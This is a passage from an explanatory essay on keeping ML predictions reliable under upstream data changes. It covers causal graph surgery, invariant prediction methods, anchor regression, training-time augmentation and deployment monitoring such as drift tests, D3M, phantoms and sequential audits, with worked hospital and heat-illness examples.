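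An ordinary model would learn that patients on aspirin are more likely to have cancer, which is true only where doctors give it mainly to smokers. Leaving aspirin out doesn't solve the problem. Aspirin relieves pain, so the link between chest pain and cancer also depends on which patients take aspirin. A method that only selects stable inputs, which the paper calls graph pruning, would have to discard both aspirin and chest pain and give every patient the same estimate.

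Subbaswamy and colleagues propose "graph surgery" instead. It keeps the aspirin variable but removes the mechanism that determines who gets aspirin, as if someone had assigned it without regard to smoking. In the notation of causal diagrams, do(aspirin) stands for such an intervention. The prediction becomes

P(cancer given pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain given cancer, aspirin),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add up to 1. Training data can supply both factors on the right, and neither depends on the hospital's prescription habits.

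Some invented numbers show the effect. Half of all patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, or 6% overall. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10% of those without. The hospital that supplied the training data gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and a new hospital does the reverse. For a patient who has chest pain despite taking aspirin, the true chance of cancer is 35% at the training hospital and 18% at the new one. The methods would give these estimates at both hospitals:

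| Method | Estimated chance of cancer | Error at training hospital | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | None | 17 points too high |
| Graph pruning | 6% | 29 points too low | 12 points too low |
| Graph surgery | 28% | 8 points too low | 9 points too high |

Surgery isn't exactly right at either hospital, because it gives the answer for a hospital where smoking has no influence on who gets aspirin. It loses some accuracy at the training hospital, but less than half as much as pruning does, and it avoids about half of the error that ordinary training makes at the new hospital.

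An algorithm checks, for each possible set of inputs, whether the training data are sufficient to calculate the prediction despite the unrecorded variables. It then picks the set with the lowest error on held-out training data, or reports failure if no set works. Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that surgery succeeds wherever pruning does and in some cases where pruning can't, including some where the mechanism behind the outcome changes.

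They also simulated the aspirin example with different prescription habits. Graph surgery's error stayed level however far the habits moved from those in the training data. Ordinary regression did better than surgery close to the training conditions but rapidly got worse further away.

### Missing causes and wrong diagrams

The argument for predicting from causes is weakest when a dataset leaves some of them out. Outdoor temperature clearly causes heat illness, but the heat model has no input for air conditioning, so its predictions would still go wrong once homes installed it. In Lucas's example, the firms' expectations were an unrecorded cause of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues point out that a model can capture a mechanism only if it has all of the mechanism's inputs, and that people can rarely claim it does.

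A hidden confounder causes a related problem. Suppose that older buildings are hotter and farther from a hospital, and that the distance makes emergencies more likely. A model that omits distance would attribute some of that effect to indoor temperature. If the city opened a clinic near the older buildings, the model would overestimate their risk, even though its only input, indoor temperature, is a real cause of emergencies.

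Predicting from causes also requires knowing what causes what, and data often aren't enough to tell. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) notes that the numbers of storks and births are correlated across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, data on storks and births fit all three causal diagrams equally well. Data on more variables can rule out some diagrams but seldom leave only one. Experiments and data from several environments can help, but people who know the subject usually have to supply much of the diagram.

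People who label inputs as causes can be wrong. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined datasets from an earlier comparison of causal and ordinary models and found that several inputs labelled as causes, such as place of birth in a dataset on income, were among those whose relation to the outcome varied most between environments. Either the labels were wrong or the datasets lacked important causes. In both cases, a model restricted to the supposed causes would not have had the stability expected in theory.

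Subbaswamy and colleagues had to guess a diagram when they tested graph surgery on real data. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather in a season that the model had not seen. They assumed that the seasons differed in how temperature, humidity and wind arose, and that unrecorded factors related to time affected both the weather and the rentals. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in 3 of the 8 tests. It beat ordinary regression in four tests and lost to it in the other four. They suggest that surgery tends to win when ordinary regression does badly, but its largest loss, an error of 54.8 against 47.7, came in the season where ordinary regression did worst. Nobody knows the true diagram, so it is hard to tell whether the assumed one was wrong or the seasons were too similar for surgery to help.

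### When the record of a cause changes

Changes in recording are a more basic difficulty, because a model receives only a record of a cause. In a causal diagram, the record is an effect of the true value, and the mechanism that produces it can change as easily as a doctor's habits. When the Boston hospital switched to new item codes, its models stopped receiving patients' heart rates along with everything else, and heart rate's connection with survival, however direct, did nothing to prevent this.

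A selection diagram can represent this if its author draws the true value and the recorded value separately, as Castro and colleagues did with a patient's anatomy and the image of it. In the wound example, S would point to the recorded contamination. Graph surgery would then drop that input, because it influences nothing else, and predict from the number of blood tests alone. The error would be 0.67 both before and after the failed join. This causal method would do the opposite of what the simple rule of using only causes recommends, since it would discard the record of the cause and keep the number of blood tests, which reflects the doctors' decisions.

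But the hospital would benefit only if it suspected the join before the join failed. If it also suspected the testing policy, surgery would leave it with no inputs. It could then only predict the average severity for every patient, with an error of 2, which is as bad as the failure it was trying to avoid.

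## The case for training on relationships that hold across settings

To use graph surgery on the wound example, a hospital would need a causal diagram and a list of the mechanisms that might change, but often nobody has either. A more statistical approach uses data from several settings to find which relationships are stable. Suppose that wound contamination predicts the severity of an infection in the same way at several hospitals, while the number of blood tests predicts it differently at each. Contamination then looks like the safer input, and a modeler can see this without knowing anything about infections.

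Developers usually discard the information this comparison needs by pooling all their data and shuffling it before training a model to minimise the average error. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling destroys the evidence of how the data differ from one source to the next. Researchers missed the effects of the Boston hospital's new record system because they had shuffled its patients' data.

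### What can serve as an environment

An environment is a setting or period in which the data come from one fixed set of processes. For a mammography model, it could be one make of X-ray machine or one version of its software. For a bank, it could be the data from one credit bureau, and for a hospital, the years before or after a new testing policy. Developers need to know which environment each case came from, but not what differs between the environments, which is useful when suppliers don't explain their changes.

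The environments must really differ, so two random halves of a dataset won't do. The split also must not depend on the outcome or its consequences. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) suggests splitting on a variable the outcome cannot have influenced, such as one that came earlier. This rule is easy to break by accident. If a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray its sickest patients at the bedside, splitting the data by machine type does not give valid environments for a model that predicts how sick patients are.

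### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and his co-authors also developed the first method discussed here, invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the mechanism that produces the outcome is the same in every environment, while those behind the inputs may change. It has three steps:

1. For each possible set of inputs, including the empty set, fit a regression that predicts the outcome.
2. Test whether the residuals (the actual outcomes minus the predictions) have the same distribution in every environment, and reject the set if they don't.
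3. Keep only the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose the first hospital is the one in the wound example, where contamination (X1) influences severity (Y), which in turn influences the number of blood tests (X2). The second hospital sees a wider range of wounds, so X1 has a variance of 4 instead of 1. Its doctors also respond less to severity, so X2 = 0.5Y + noise instead of Y + noise. With plenty of data, the regressions would give:

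| Inputs | Best prediction, first hospital | Best prediction, second hospital | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| X1 | X1 | X1 | 1 and 1 | Passes |
| X2 | 0.67 X2 | 1.11 X2 | 0.67 and 2.22 | Rejected |
| Both | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2 | 0.5 and 0.8 | Rejected |

Only the set with X1 alone passes, so the method correctly names contamination as the cause.

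The method can miss real causes, but it limits the chance of naming false ones. If the two hospitals had the same mix of wounds and differed only in their testing, severity would vary equally at both, and the empty set would pass too. Because the empty set contains no inputs, the method would name no causes. If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a set that should pass, the set of true causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, step 3 removes every input outside it, so there is at least a 95% chance that every input the method names is a real cause.

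Peters and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated scenarios. Their method identified a false cause at most about 5% of the time, whereas each of the six alternatives did so at least 40% of the time in some scenarios. But their method was best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a method called LiNGAM.

If the outcome's own mechanism differs between environments, for example because some homes install air conditioning, every set of predictors may fail the invariance test. The developers then have no invariant model, but the failures warn them that the mechanism may differ.

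Testing every set is also slow, because each extra input doubles the number of sets. Twenty inputs give about a million sets, and the 181 codes in the Boston intensive care data would give far too many to test. When Peters and colleagues applied the method to 6,170 yeast genes, they first used another algorithm to pick ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested sets of at most three. The method makes little sense for images, since no single pixel causes a diagnosis.

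### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and his co-authors wanted a method that would work for images. Instead of choosing among the inputs, their model learns to compute new features from them. Φ is the function that turns an image into features, w is the final step that turns features into a prediction, and R^e is the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation looks for the Φ and w that

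minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments,

subject to the condition that w is the best possible final step for Φ in each environment separately. If the features included a scanner's typical brightness, the best way to use them would differ between scanners, and the condition would rule them out.

Checking the condition exactly would require a separate round of training for each environment, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. It fixes w at 1 and minimises

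Σ [R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the scores there are too close to zero or too far from it. The weight λ sets how much this counts relative to the average error.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. The colour, red or green, matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

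Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each picture to two values, shape and colour, each of which is +1 or −1, like the label. This makes it possible to do the calculation by hand. The error is half the squared difference between score and label. One simple model gives a score of 0.7 times the colour, and another gives 0.5 times the shape:

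| Model | Errors in training | Slopes in training | Error in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 and 0.325 | −0.07 and 0.07 | 1.305 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0.375 |

Ordinary training selects the colour model because its errors total 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape model. But the colour model is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, which adds a penalty of 0.0098λ. When λ is above about 24.5, the shape model has the lower sum of error and penalty.

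On the actual pictures, a model trained the ordinary way was right 87.4% of the time in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. With invariant risk minimisation, the figures were 70.8% and 66.9%. An ordinary model given only grey versions of the pictures reached 73.0% in the test environment, so invariant risk minimisation achieved most of the accuracy available from shape alone, without anyone specifying that colour should be ignored.

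However, the penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. It checks one number per environment, and a model can get that number right while still using colour. Kamath and colleagues changed the example so that 10% of labels are wrong and colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Among models with zero penalty, the one with the lowest training error uses both shape and colour. When the colours reverse, its error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a model that uses only shape. They also showed that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

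### Penalising unequal errors

The colour model also betrays itself by being more accurate in one training environment than in the other. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise this directly. Their method minimises

Σ R^e + β × (variance of the R^e across environments),

where β is a weight like λ. It may accept a higher error in the easiest environment to bring the others level. On the coloured digits it was right 68.7% of the time in the test environment. Simply minimising the error in the worst training environment gave 22.3%, because colour was a good guide in both. Some accuracies in this comparison came from tuning on the test environment, which nobody can do for an upstream change that hasn't happened yet.

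A penalty on unequal errors works badly when some environments are inherently harder than others. If an old scanner produces noisier images, even the best possible model will make more mistakes on them, and the penalty pushes the model to do worse on images from a newer scanner too. Krueger and colleagues found that their penalty performed poorly in simulations of this kind, where invariant risk minimisation did better. The penalty does better when the mix of cases also differs between environments.

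### Anchor regression

These methods try to protect against changes of any size, which can be expensive if the changes that actually occur are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, let the developer choose how much protection to buy. An anchor is a variable A that records the environment, such as the hospital or the batch, and that none of the other variables influence. The method splits each residual into the part that A can explain and the rest, then minimises

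(average squared rest) + γ × (average squared part explained by A).

With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. Higher values make the model avoid errors that are systematic within an environment.

One of their examples could describe two hospitals that give the same drug. X is the dose, H is how ill the patient is, which nobody recorded, and Y is a score for side effects. All are measured from their averages, and each noise term has a variance of 1, as does H:

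X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise.

A is 1 at the hospital with the more generous dosing policy and −1 at the other. Ordinary regression predicts 1.67X. This is more than the drug's real effect, because a high dose is also a sign of a very ill patient. If a new policy raises everyone's dose, the model will mistake the policy for illness. These are the mean squared errors when the policy shifts all doses by different amounts:

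| Model | Prediction | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 X | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 X | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1.00 X | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The hospitals in the training data differ from the average by 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in linear systems like this one, anchor regression has the lowest possible worst-case error over all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training, or up to 2.24 for γ = 5. The causal model is the best choice only for shifts above about 3.5.

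The protection also covers only the ways in which the training environments differed, so data from hospitals with different dosing policies would not prepare the model for other kinds of change. Similarly, the causal model protects against shifts in the dose but not in the unrecorded illness. In another of the paper's examples, where the shift affected the unrecorded variable, the causal model did worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every size of shift.

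The method can handle some changes in how readings are recorded. If half the care homes' thermometers read one degree high and half one degree low, setting γ to 4 would protect a linear heat model against offsets of up to two degrees. It would not protect against a switch to Celsius, which rescales the readings instead of shifting them all by the same amount.

### How many environments it takes

In the digits example, two environments were enough to expose colour as an unreliable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that two is often too few. They divide the features behind the data into invariant ones, whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere, and environmental ones, whose relation to it varies. When the data are a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimisation is guaranteed to find the best invariant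 model only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a model that also uses environmental features satisfies the invariance condition with a lower training error, so the method selects it, even with unlimited data from each environment.

An example with two hospitals and two environmental features shows why. Suppose that scans of patients with a disease are brighter and sharper than average, and scans of other patients are darker and blurrier by the same amounts. At the first hospital the differences are 3 units of brightness and 1 of sharpness, and at the second they are 1 and 3. Each difference varies between the hospitals, but their sum is 4 at both, so a model can rely on the sum and still meet the condition. A third hospital with differences of 1 and 1 would reveal this reliance, because the sum there would be 2.

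Real scans probably have far more than two environmental features. The Scottish screening service had five X-ray machines and two software versions, which would make ten environments at most. Other methods have demanding requirements too:

| Method | What the linear theory asks of the environments |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | A separate intervention on every input is enough; for some causal structures, a single one is |
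| Invariant risk minimisation | More environments than environmental features |
| Penalty on unequal errors | Three different interventions on every input are enough |
| Anchor regression | No minimum number, but protection only in the directions they cover |

Arjovsky and colleagues described their estimate of how many environments are needed as pessimistic, because two had often been enough in their experiments. But they had no guarantee for nonlinear models, which include nearly all image models.

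For those, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can use only invariant features on cases resembling the training data and behave like an ordinary model on everything else. With 100 environmental features, such a model could differ from the ideal invariant model on fewer than four in a million training cases, so its penalty would be almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it would fail as an ordinarily trained model does, and if the environmental correlations reversed, it could be wrong nearly every time. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model, but it does mean that a low penalty is poor evidence that a model will survive an upstream change. The same result holds for penalties on unequal errors.

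### Changes that no training environment contains

All these methods infer which relationships can change from the changes already present in the training data. Suppose the two hospitals in the wound example treat different kinds of wounds but have the same testing policy. The best model that uses both inputs is then the same at both hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation would select this model because it is invariant and more accurate than one that uses contamination alone. But its error triples when a hospital starts ordering tests on a fixed schedule. Invariant causal prediction would select only contamination, because the set with X1 alone also passes, but a developer who wanted accurate predictions would have little reason to leave out the tests.

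*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the training environments do not vary the right factors. For example, if a mammography model is trained on data from many hospitals whose machines all run version 1.7, the data do not show which image features version 1.8 will alter. Adding more hospitals would help only if some of them had already upgraded.

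### What newer theory adds

Recent work relaxes some of these limits but makes other assumptions. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) handles large numbers of inputs by first screening out irrelevant ones, so the method's requirements grow only logarithmically with the total number. It also allows nonlinear relationships. Because several sets of inputs can be invariant, the method looks for the smallest, which is the set of direct causes only if the environments meet two separate conditions.

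*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, among models with equal errors in all environments, the most accurate one recovers the true causal coefficients of a linear system. This result does not require three interventions on every input, but the noise in the outcome must be equally large in every environment, and the environments must vary enough that only one solution fits.

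For nonlinear models, *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) trains random forests to do as well as possible in the training environment where they perform worst. Its guarantee extends to new environments in which the relation between inputs and outcome is a mixture of those in training, provided that the distribution of inputs stays the same and the noise is equal across environments. If one environment is noisier, the method can learn that environment's relation and ignore the others.

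*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) considers many environments with little data in each, such as hundreds of small clinics. Its method finds the invariant inputs as the number of environments grows, provided that all of them come from one common distribution and that small samples don't bias the comparison too much. A software update that no clinic has installed falls outside that distribution, so this result doesn't cover it. Late labels are a further difficulty because the newest environment has the fewest known outcomes. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) derives error bounds for environments where some labels are missing.

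### Simulating changes during training

Developers who can guess what will change can alter copies of their training data to imitate the change, without waiting for an environment that contains it. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which looks for invariances that aren't known in advance.

The simplest change to simulate is extra noise. Suppose the hospital in the wound example expects a new record system to miss some blood tests and count others twice, adding noise with a variance of 1 to X2. If the developers add such noise to X2 during training, the best prediction changes from 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 to 0.67 X1 + 0.33 X2:

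| Model | Error if nothing changes | Error with the extra noise | Error if tests follow a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Training with simulated noise | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.22 |

The protection is easy to add, and it also helps slightly against a change in testing policy that the developers did not simulate. In linear regression, they can use ridge regression, a standard technique that penalises large coefficients, instead of generating the noise. The two are equivalent because, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues note, random measurement error adds its variance times the squared coefficient to the expected error.

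Developers of image models can do the same by varying brightness, sharpness and noise, or by processing the same raw images with two versions of a machine's software. They can also force the model's features to have the same distribution for every scanner. But if one clinic has more cancer patients, its images should look different, and removing that difference may remove signs of cancer. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) warn in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that strong alignment of this kind in object detection can erase structure that the task needs.

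A simulation also can't restore information that the change destroys. The health service could prepare for a switch to Celsius by adding a converted copy of every temperature to its training data. A reading of 35 could then mean either 35°F, just above freezing, or 35°C, which is 95°F. If both were equally common in the data, the model would put the chance of an emergency at 0.1, when the true chance is either 0 or 0.2. The model would do better with the date as an extra input, because it could learn that 35 in July almost certainly means Celsius.

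## The case for monitoring the deployed model and correcting it

Simulating a change during training helps only if somebody thinks of the change. The heat model's developers might think of Celsius, but few people would think to prepare a mammography model for the next version of an X-ray machine's software. Notices and causal diagrams have the same limitation. Supporters of monitoring conclude that nobody can list every upstream change in advance, so operators should watch for the effects and respond quickly.

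An operator can notice that a model's scores have doubled without knowing why. But most checks can't raise an alarm until the live data have changed, and by then the model has usually made some bad predictions. The number of bad predictions depends largely on what the operator can check against. Some checks need only the inputs and predictions, some need inputs with a known correct result, and some need the true outcomes.

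### Rules on the inputs

The checks that take the least work are rules that software applies before the model runs. Besides range rules, a team can limit how many values are missing, how many rows are duplicates and how late the data arrive. In the four hospital models that Kopanitsa followed, missing and late inputs were the best sign of declining performance.

A rule can also check the upstream process. In Scotland, a rule that held back images whose headers listed an untested software version would have raised an alarm on the first image after each upgrade.

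Such a rule would have to cover many software versions and settings. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, collected header data from 498 mammography systems in the UK, mostly over a single year. Each of the seven machine models was running between two and seven versions of its workstation software, with between three and ten versions or settings of its image processing. One Siemens machine had settings that no other Siemens machine in the audit shared. Manufacturers also store this information in different places, and Hologic puts up to 145 values into one header field, so somebody would have to write the rule separately for each make. A rule can also check only what the upstream process records, so it could not check the unit of the thermometer readings in the heat example, which are sent without one.

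### Comparing new data with old

A two-sample test compares recent data with data from a period when the model worked. For example, a bank might compare the recorded incomes of 200 loan applicants from last year with those of 200 from this month and find that the averages differ by £2,000. To judge whether chance could explain this, the bank pools the 400 incomes, splits them at random into two groups of 200 and notes the difference between the averages. It repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give a difference of £2,000 or more, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

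False alarms become likely when there are many inputs. A bank that tested 60 unrelated inputs this way would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm every time it ran the tests. Tests on large samples also detect shifts that hardly ever matter. With 100,000 cases in each sample, a test will usually detect a shift of little more than 1% of a standard deviation.

One alternative is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than chance on cases left out of its training, the data have changed. This replaces 60 tests with one and can detect changes in how inputs combine. However, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, note that such a classifier doesn't show which input changed. Testing each input separately can also miss harmful changes. When they added noise to a dataset used to predict reoffending, these tests missed a subtle change in the ages that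 raised the model's false positive rate.

Another option is to test the model's outputs, which avoids flagging input changes that don't affect the scores. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow statistical process control from factories. A team works out the normal range of some quantity, such as the weekly recall rate, and investigates whenever a value falls outside it. This method would easily have caught the jumps in Mia's recall rate.

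But some failures leave both inputs and outputs looking normal, so only tests that use outcomes can detect them. For example, if care homes install air conditioning, emergencies become rarer while the outdoor temperatures and the model's scores stay the same.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some monitoring tools try to estimate a model's accuracy from the probabilities it assigns to its predictions. If those probabilities average 0.9, about 90% of the predictions should be right. Zafar and his co-authors note that this works if the sample is large and the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events the model gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

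An upstream change can easily break that condition. Suppose that after the switch to Celsius, the heat model gives each of ten homes a 1% chance of an emergency on a 95°F day. Its estimated accuracy is 99%, but if four of the homes have an emergency, its real accuracy is 60%. Calibration can also fade slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of seven models that predict kidney injury. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates.

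### Disagreement between plausible models

Many different models can fit the same training data and still disagree about unfamiliar cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M, which needs no labels for the live data and no access to the training data once it is running. It has three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. The average of this distribution gives the model's actual prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.
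2. Calibrate on held-out data from the training period. For each of many random batches of, say, 100 cases, draw several alternative sets of predictions. Count how often each set differs from the actual predictions, and record the highest disagreement rate.
3. Deploy the model and calculate the same highest rate for each batch of 100 live cases. Raise an alarm if it exceeds 95% of the rates recorded in step 2.

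For example, if the highest disagreement was 12% or less in 95% of the calibration batches, a live batch that reached 20% would set off the alarm. When nothing has changed, about one batch in 20 will still set it off by chance.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient in general internal medicine will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. This model got clearly worse, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the decline, so D3M's advantage on the hospital data was in raising fewer alarms over harmless changes.

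Other tests covered changes that were known to do harm. One dataset contains images of lymph node tissue from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Another contains heart disease records from hospitals with different patients and different ways of collecting data. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that four of the methods detected from 10 or 50 cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%:

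| Method | Tissue, 10 cases | Tissue, 50 cases | Heart, 10 cases | Heart, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |
| Detectron (an earlier disagreement method) | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Classifier that tells old cases from new | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |

Detectron did slightly better than D3M overall, but it needs the training data and has to train new models during monitoring. This may be impossible where privacy rules restrict access to patients' records. D3M's results on the heart data varied widely, and with 50 cases its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

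Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M detects harmful shifts, but the proof assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The thermometer switch breaks this assumption in the recorded data. Any model that fits years of Fahrenheit readings will predict no heat emergencies at 35, so the alternatives would agree with the deployed model and D3M would probably stay below its threshold. If the model is weak and the alternatives already disagree a lot on familiar data, D3M may detect a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

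### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, measured how well drift alarms match real harm in simulations of a mobile phone network. A phone's signal gets distorted on its way to the base station, which has to estimate the distortion to decode the message. Phones therefore send "pilots", signals whose content the base station already knows. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the distortion but withheld a quarter of the pilots from it. They then compared its estimates with what the base station received at the withheld pilots, after correcting for noise. This let them approximate the neural network's error without knowing the true distortion.

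They set three monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate under one standard set of conditions. One used the withheld pilots, one measured drift in the inputs, and one measured drift in the network's internal activity. In one comparison, the input monitor flagged 43% of the time windows from an environment where the network did well, but only 13% from one where its performance was severely degraded. The next table covers all the conditions they tested. A window counts as harmful if the conditions raised the network's error to at least 1.5 times its normal level, and as benign if the error was at most 1.2 times normal.

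| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in inputs | 38% | 31% |

Collecting more data before each decision widened the gap between the monitors. When the researchers averaged over five windows, the pilot monitor caught 96% of harmful windows and flagged 8% of benign ones, while the two drift monitors flagged 60% and 53% of the benign ones. The benign environments differed from the standard one, so more data made the drift monitors more likely to flag them, even though the differences were harmless.

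These are simulations of one small network, and the exact rates won't carry over to hospitals or banks. The general lesson probably will, since a two-sample test can't distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. Teams that receive an alarm for every harmless change also tend to stop reading the alarms. The pilot monitor did better because every transmission included something with a known answer, and few other systems have this unless their operators add it.

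### Reference inputs

A reference input is an input with a known correct result that operators send through the live system to check that it still behaves as before. The health service could put one thermometer from each delivery in a cabinet heated to exactly 95°F. If the system receives 35, that one reading shows the switch to Celsius. The test works in any weather, so staff can run it in January, months before the first bad prediction.

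The reference input has to pass through the process that might change. If the health service typed the number 95 directly into the model, the score would look normal even if every thermometer in the city had switched to Celsius.

Hospitals already do something similar with X-ray machines. Medical physicists in the UK routinely take images of test objects called phantoms, and the one in the mammography audit contains structures that resemble breast tissue. Mackenzie and colleagues compared images of the same phantom taken on one Fujifilm machine before and after an update to its image processing. The later image had visibly more contrast. A clinic could also run its AI on such images and investigate any change in the score.

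A phantom shows whether something has changed better than it shows how much the change matters. Image processing may treat real tissue differently from a phantom, and individual phantoms vary so much that a clinic has to reuse the same one. Tests can also be infrequent. One of the physics departments in the audit typically tests each machine every six months, so an AI could give wrong scores for months after an upgrade before a test detects the change.

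Rescanning real samples, where possible, avoids the first problem. *UWarp* (2025) describes a test in which researchers scanned the same tissue slides on five scanners. They took 5,000 small patches from one scanner's images and the matching patches from the others, then ran them through a model that predicts how breast cancer will respond to treatment. The tissue was the same each time, so differences in the scores reflected the scanning. Screening services can't do this with mammograms without exposing women to extra X-rays.

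For a language model, the equivalent is a fixed set of prompts. Guan and colleagues cite a study that asked GPT-4 questions from a radiology exam and repeated them several months later. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Language models can give different answers to the same question on the same day, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 had got worse, or even that anyone had changed it. An operator should ask each question several times at the start to measure this variation, and track how many answers are right as well as how many have changed.

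External test sets work in much the same way. Each year, the UK's PERFORMS scheme gives mammogram readers a set of difficult cases with known diagnoses. Researchers ran two successive versions of a commercial AI on 600 of these cases and found AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94, a difference that could easily be chance. Such a test can quickly check an update to the AI itself. But the images are stored, so the result would be the same before and after a software upgrade on a clinic's own X-ray machines. The same is true of the reference datasets that *Artificial intelligence in medicine* recommends manufacturers supply, along with limits on how much the results may change after an upgrade. A clinic needs both test sets and phantom checks, because a phantom alone can't show whether the AI still finds cancers.

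### How many outcomes an audit needs

To discover that air conditioning has made its model too pessimistic, the health service needs to know which homes had emergencies. The simplest method is an audit, in which the team picks some predictions at random, finds out what happened and calculates the share that were right. The choice has to be random. If a screening service follows up only the women its AI recommends for recall, it won't learn how many cancers the AI missed.

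Suppose a model used to be right 90% of the time (p₀), and the team wants to know if accuracy has fallen to p₁. The required number of cases is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If accuracy has dropped to 80%, the top of the fraction is 0.83 and the bottom is 0.1, so n is about 69. If it has dropped only to 88%, a fall one-fifth as large, the bottom is 0.02 and n is about 1,470, so the audit needs 21 times as many cases.

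Rare outcomes make this harder. To find out whether a mammography AI now catches 80% of cancers instead of 90%, a service needs 69 women with cancer. If one woman in 100 has it, that means about 6,900 screenings. According to the UK mammography audit, a mammogram should ideally count as normal only after the woman's next screening. An audit can therefore confirm a large failure fairly soon after the outcomes arrive, but it may take years to confirm a small decline in a model's performance on a rare outcome.

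### Checking continuously

Most teams would rather check every week than wait for one large audit. But if they run an ordinary 5% test on each week's cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Sequential tests avoid this problem.

In a simple version, the team starts with a score of 1. Each time an outcome arrives, it multiplies the score by 2 if the prediction was wrong and by 0.89 if it was right. These numbers are how likely each result would be at 80% accuracy, divided by how likely it would be at 90% (0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9). As long as accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is

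0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1,

so the expected score stays at 1. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can look after every case, for as long as it likes, and sound the alarm at 20 without exceeding a 5% risk of a false one. If accuracy is 80% from the start, this takes about 73 cases on average, close to the 69 of the single audit.

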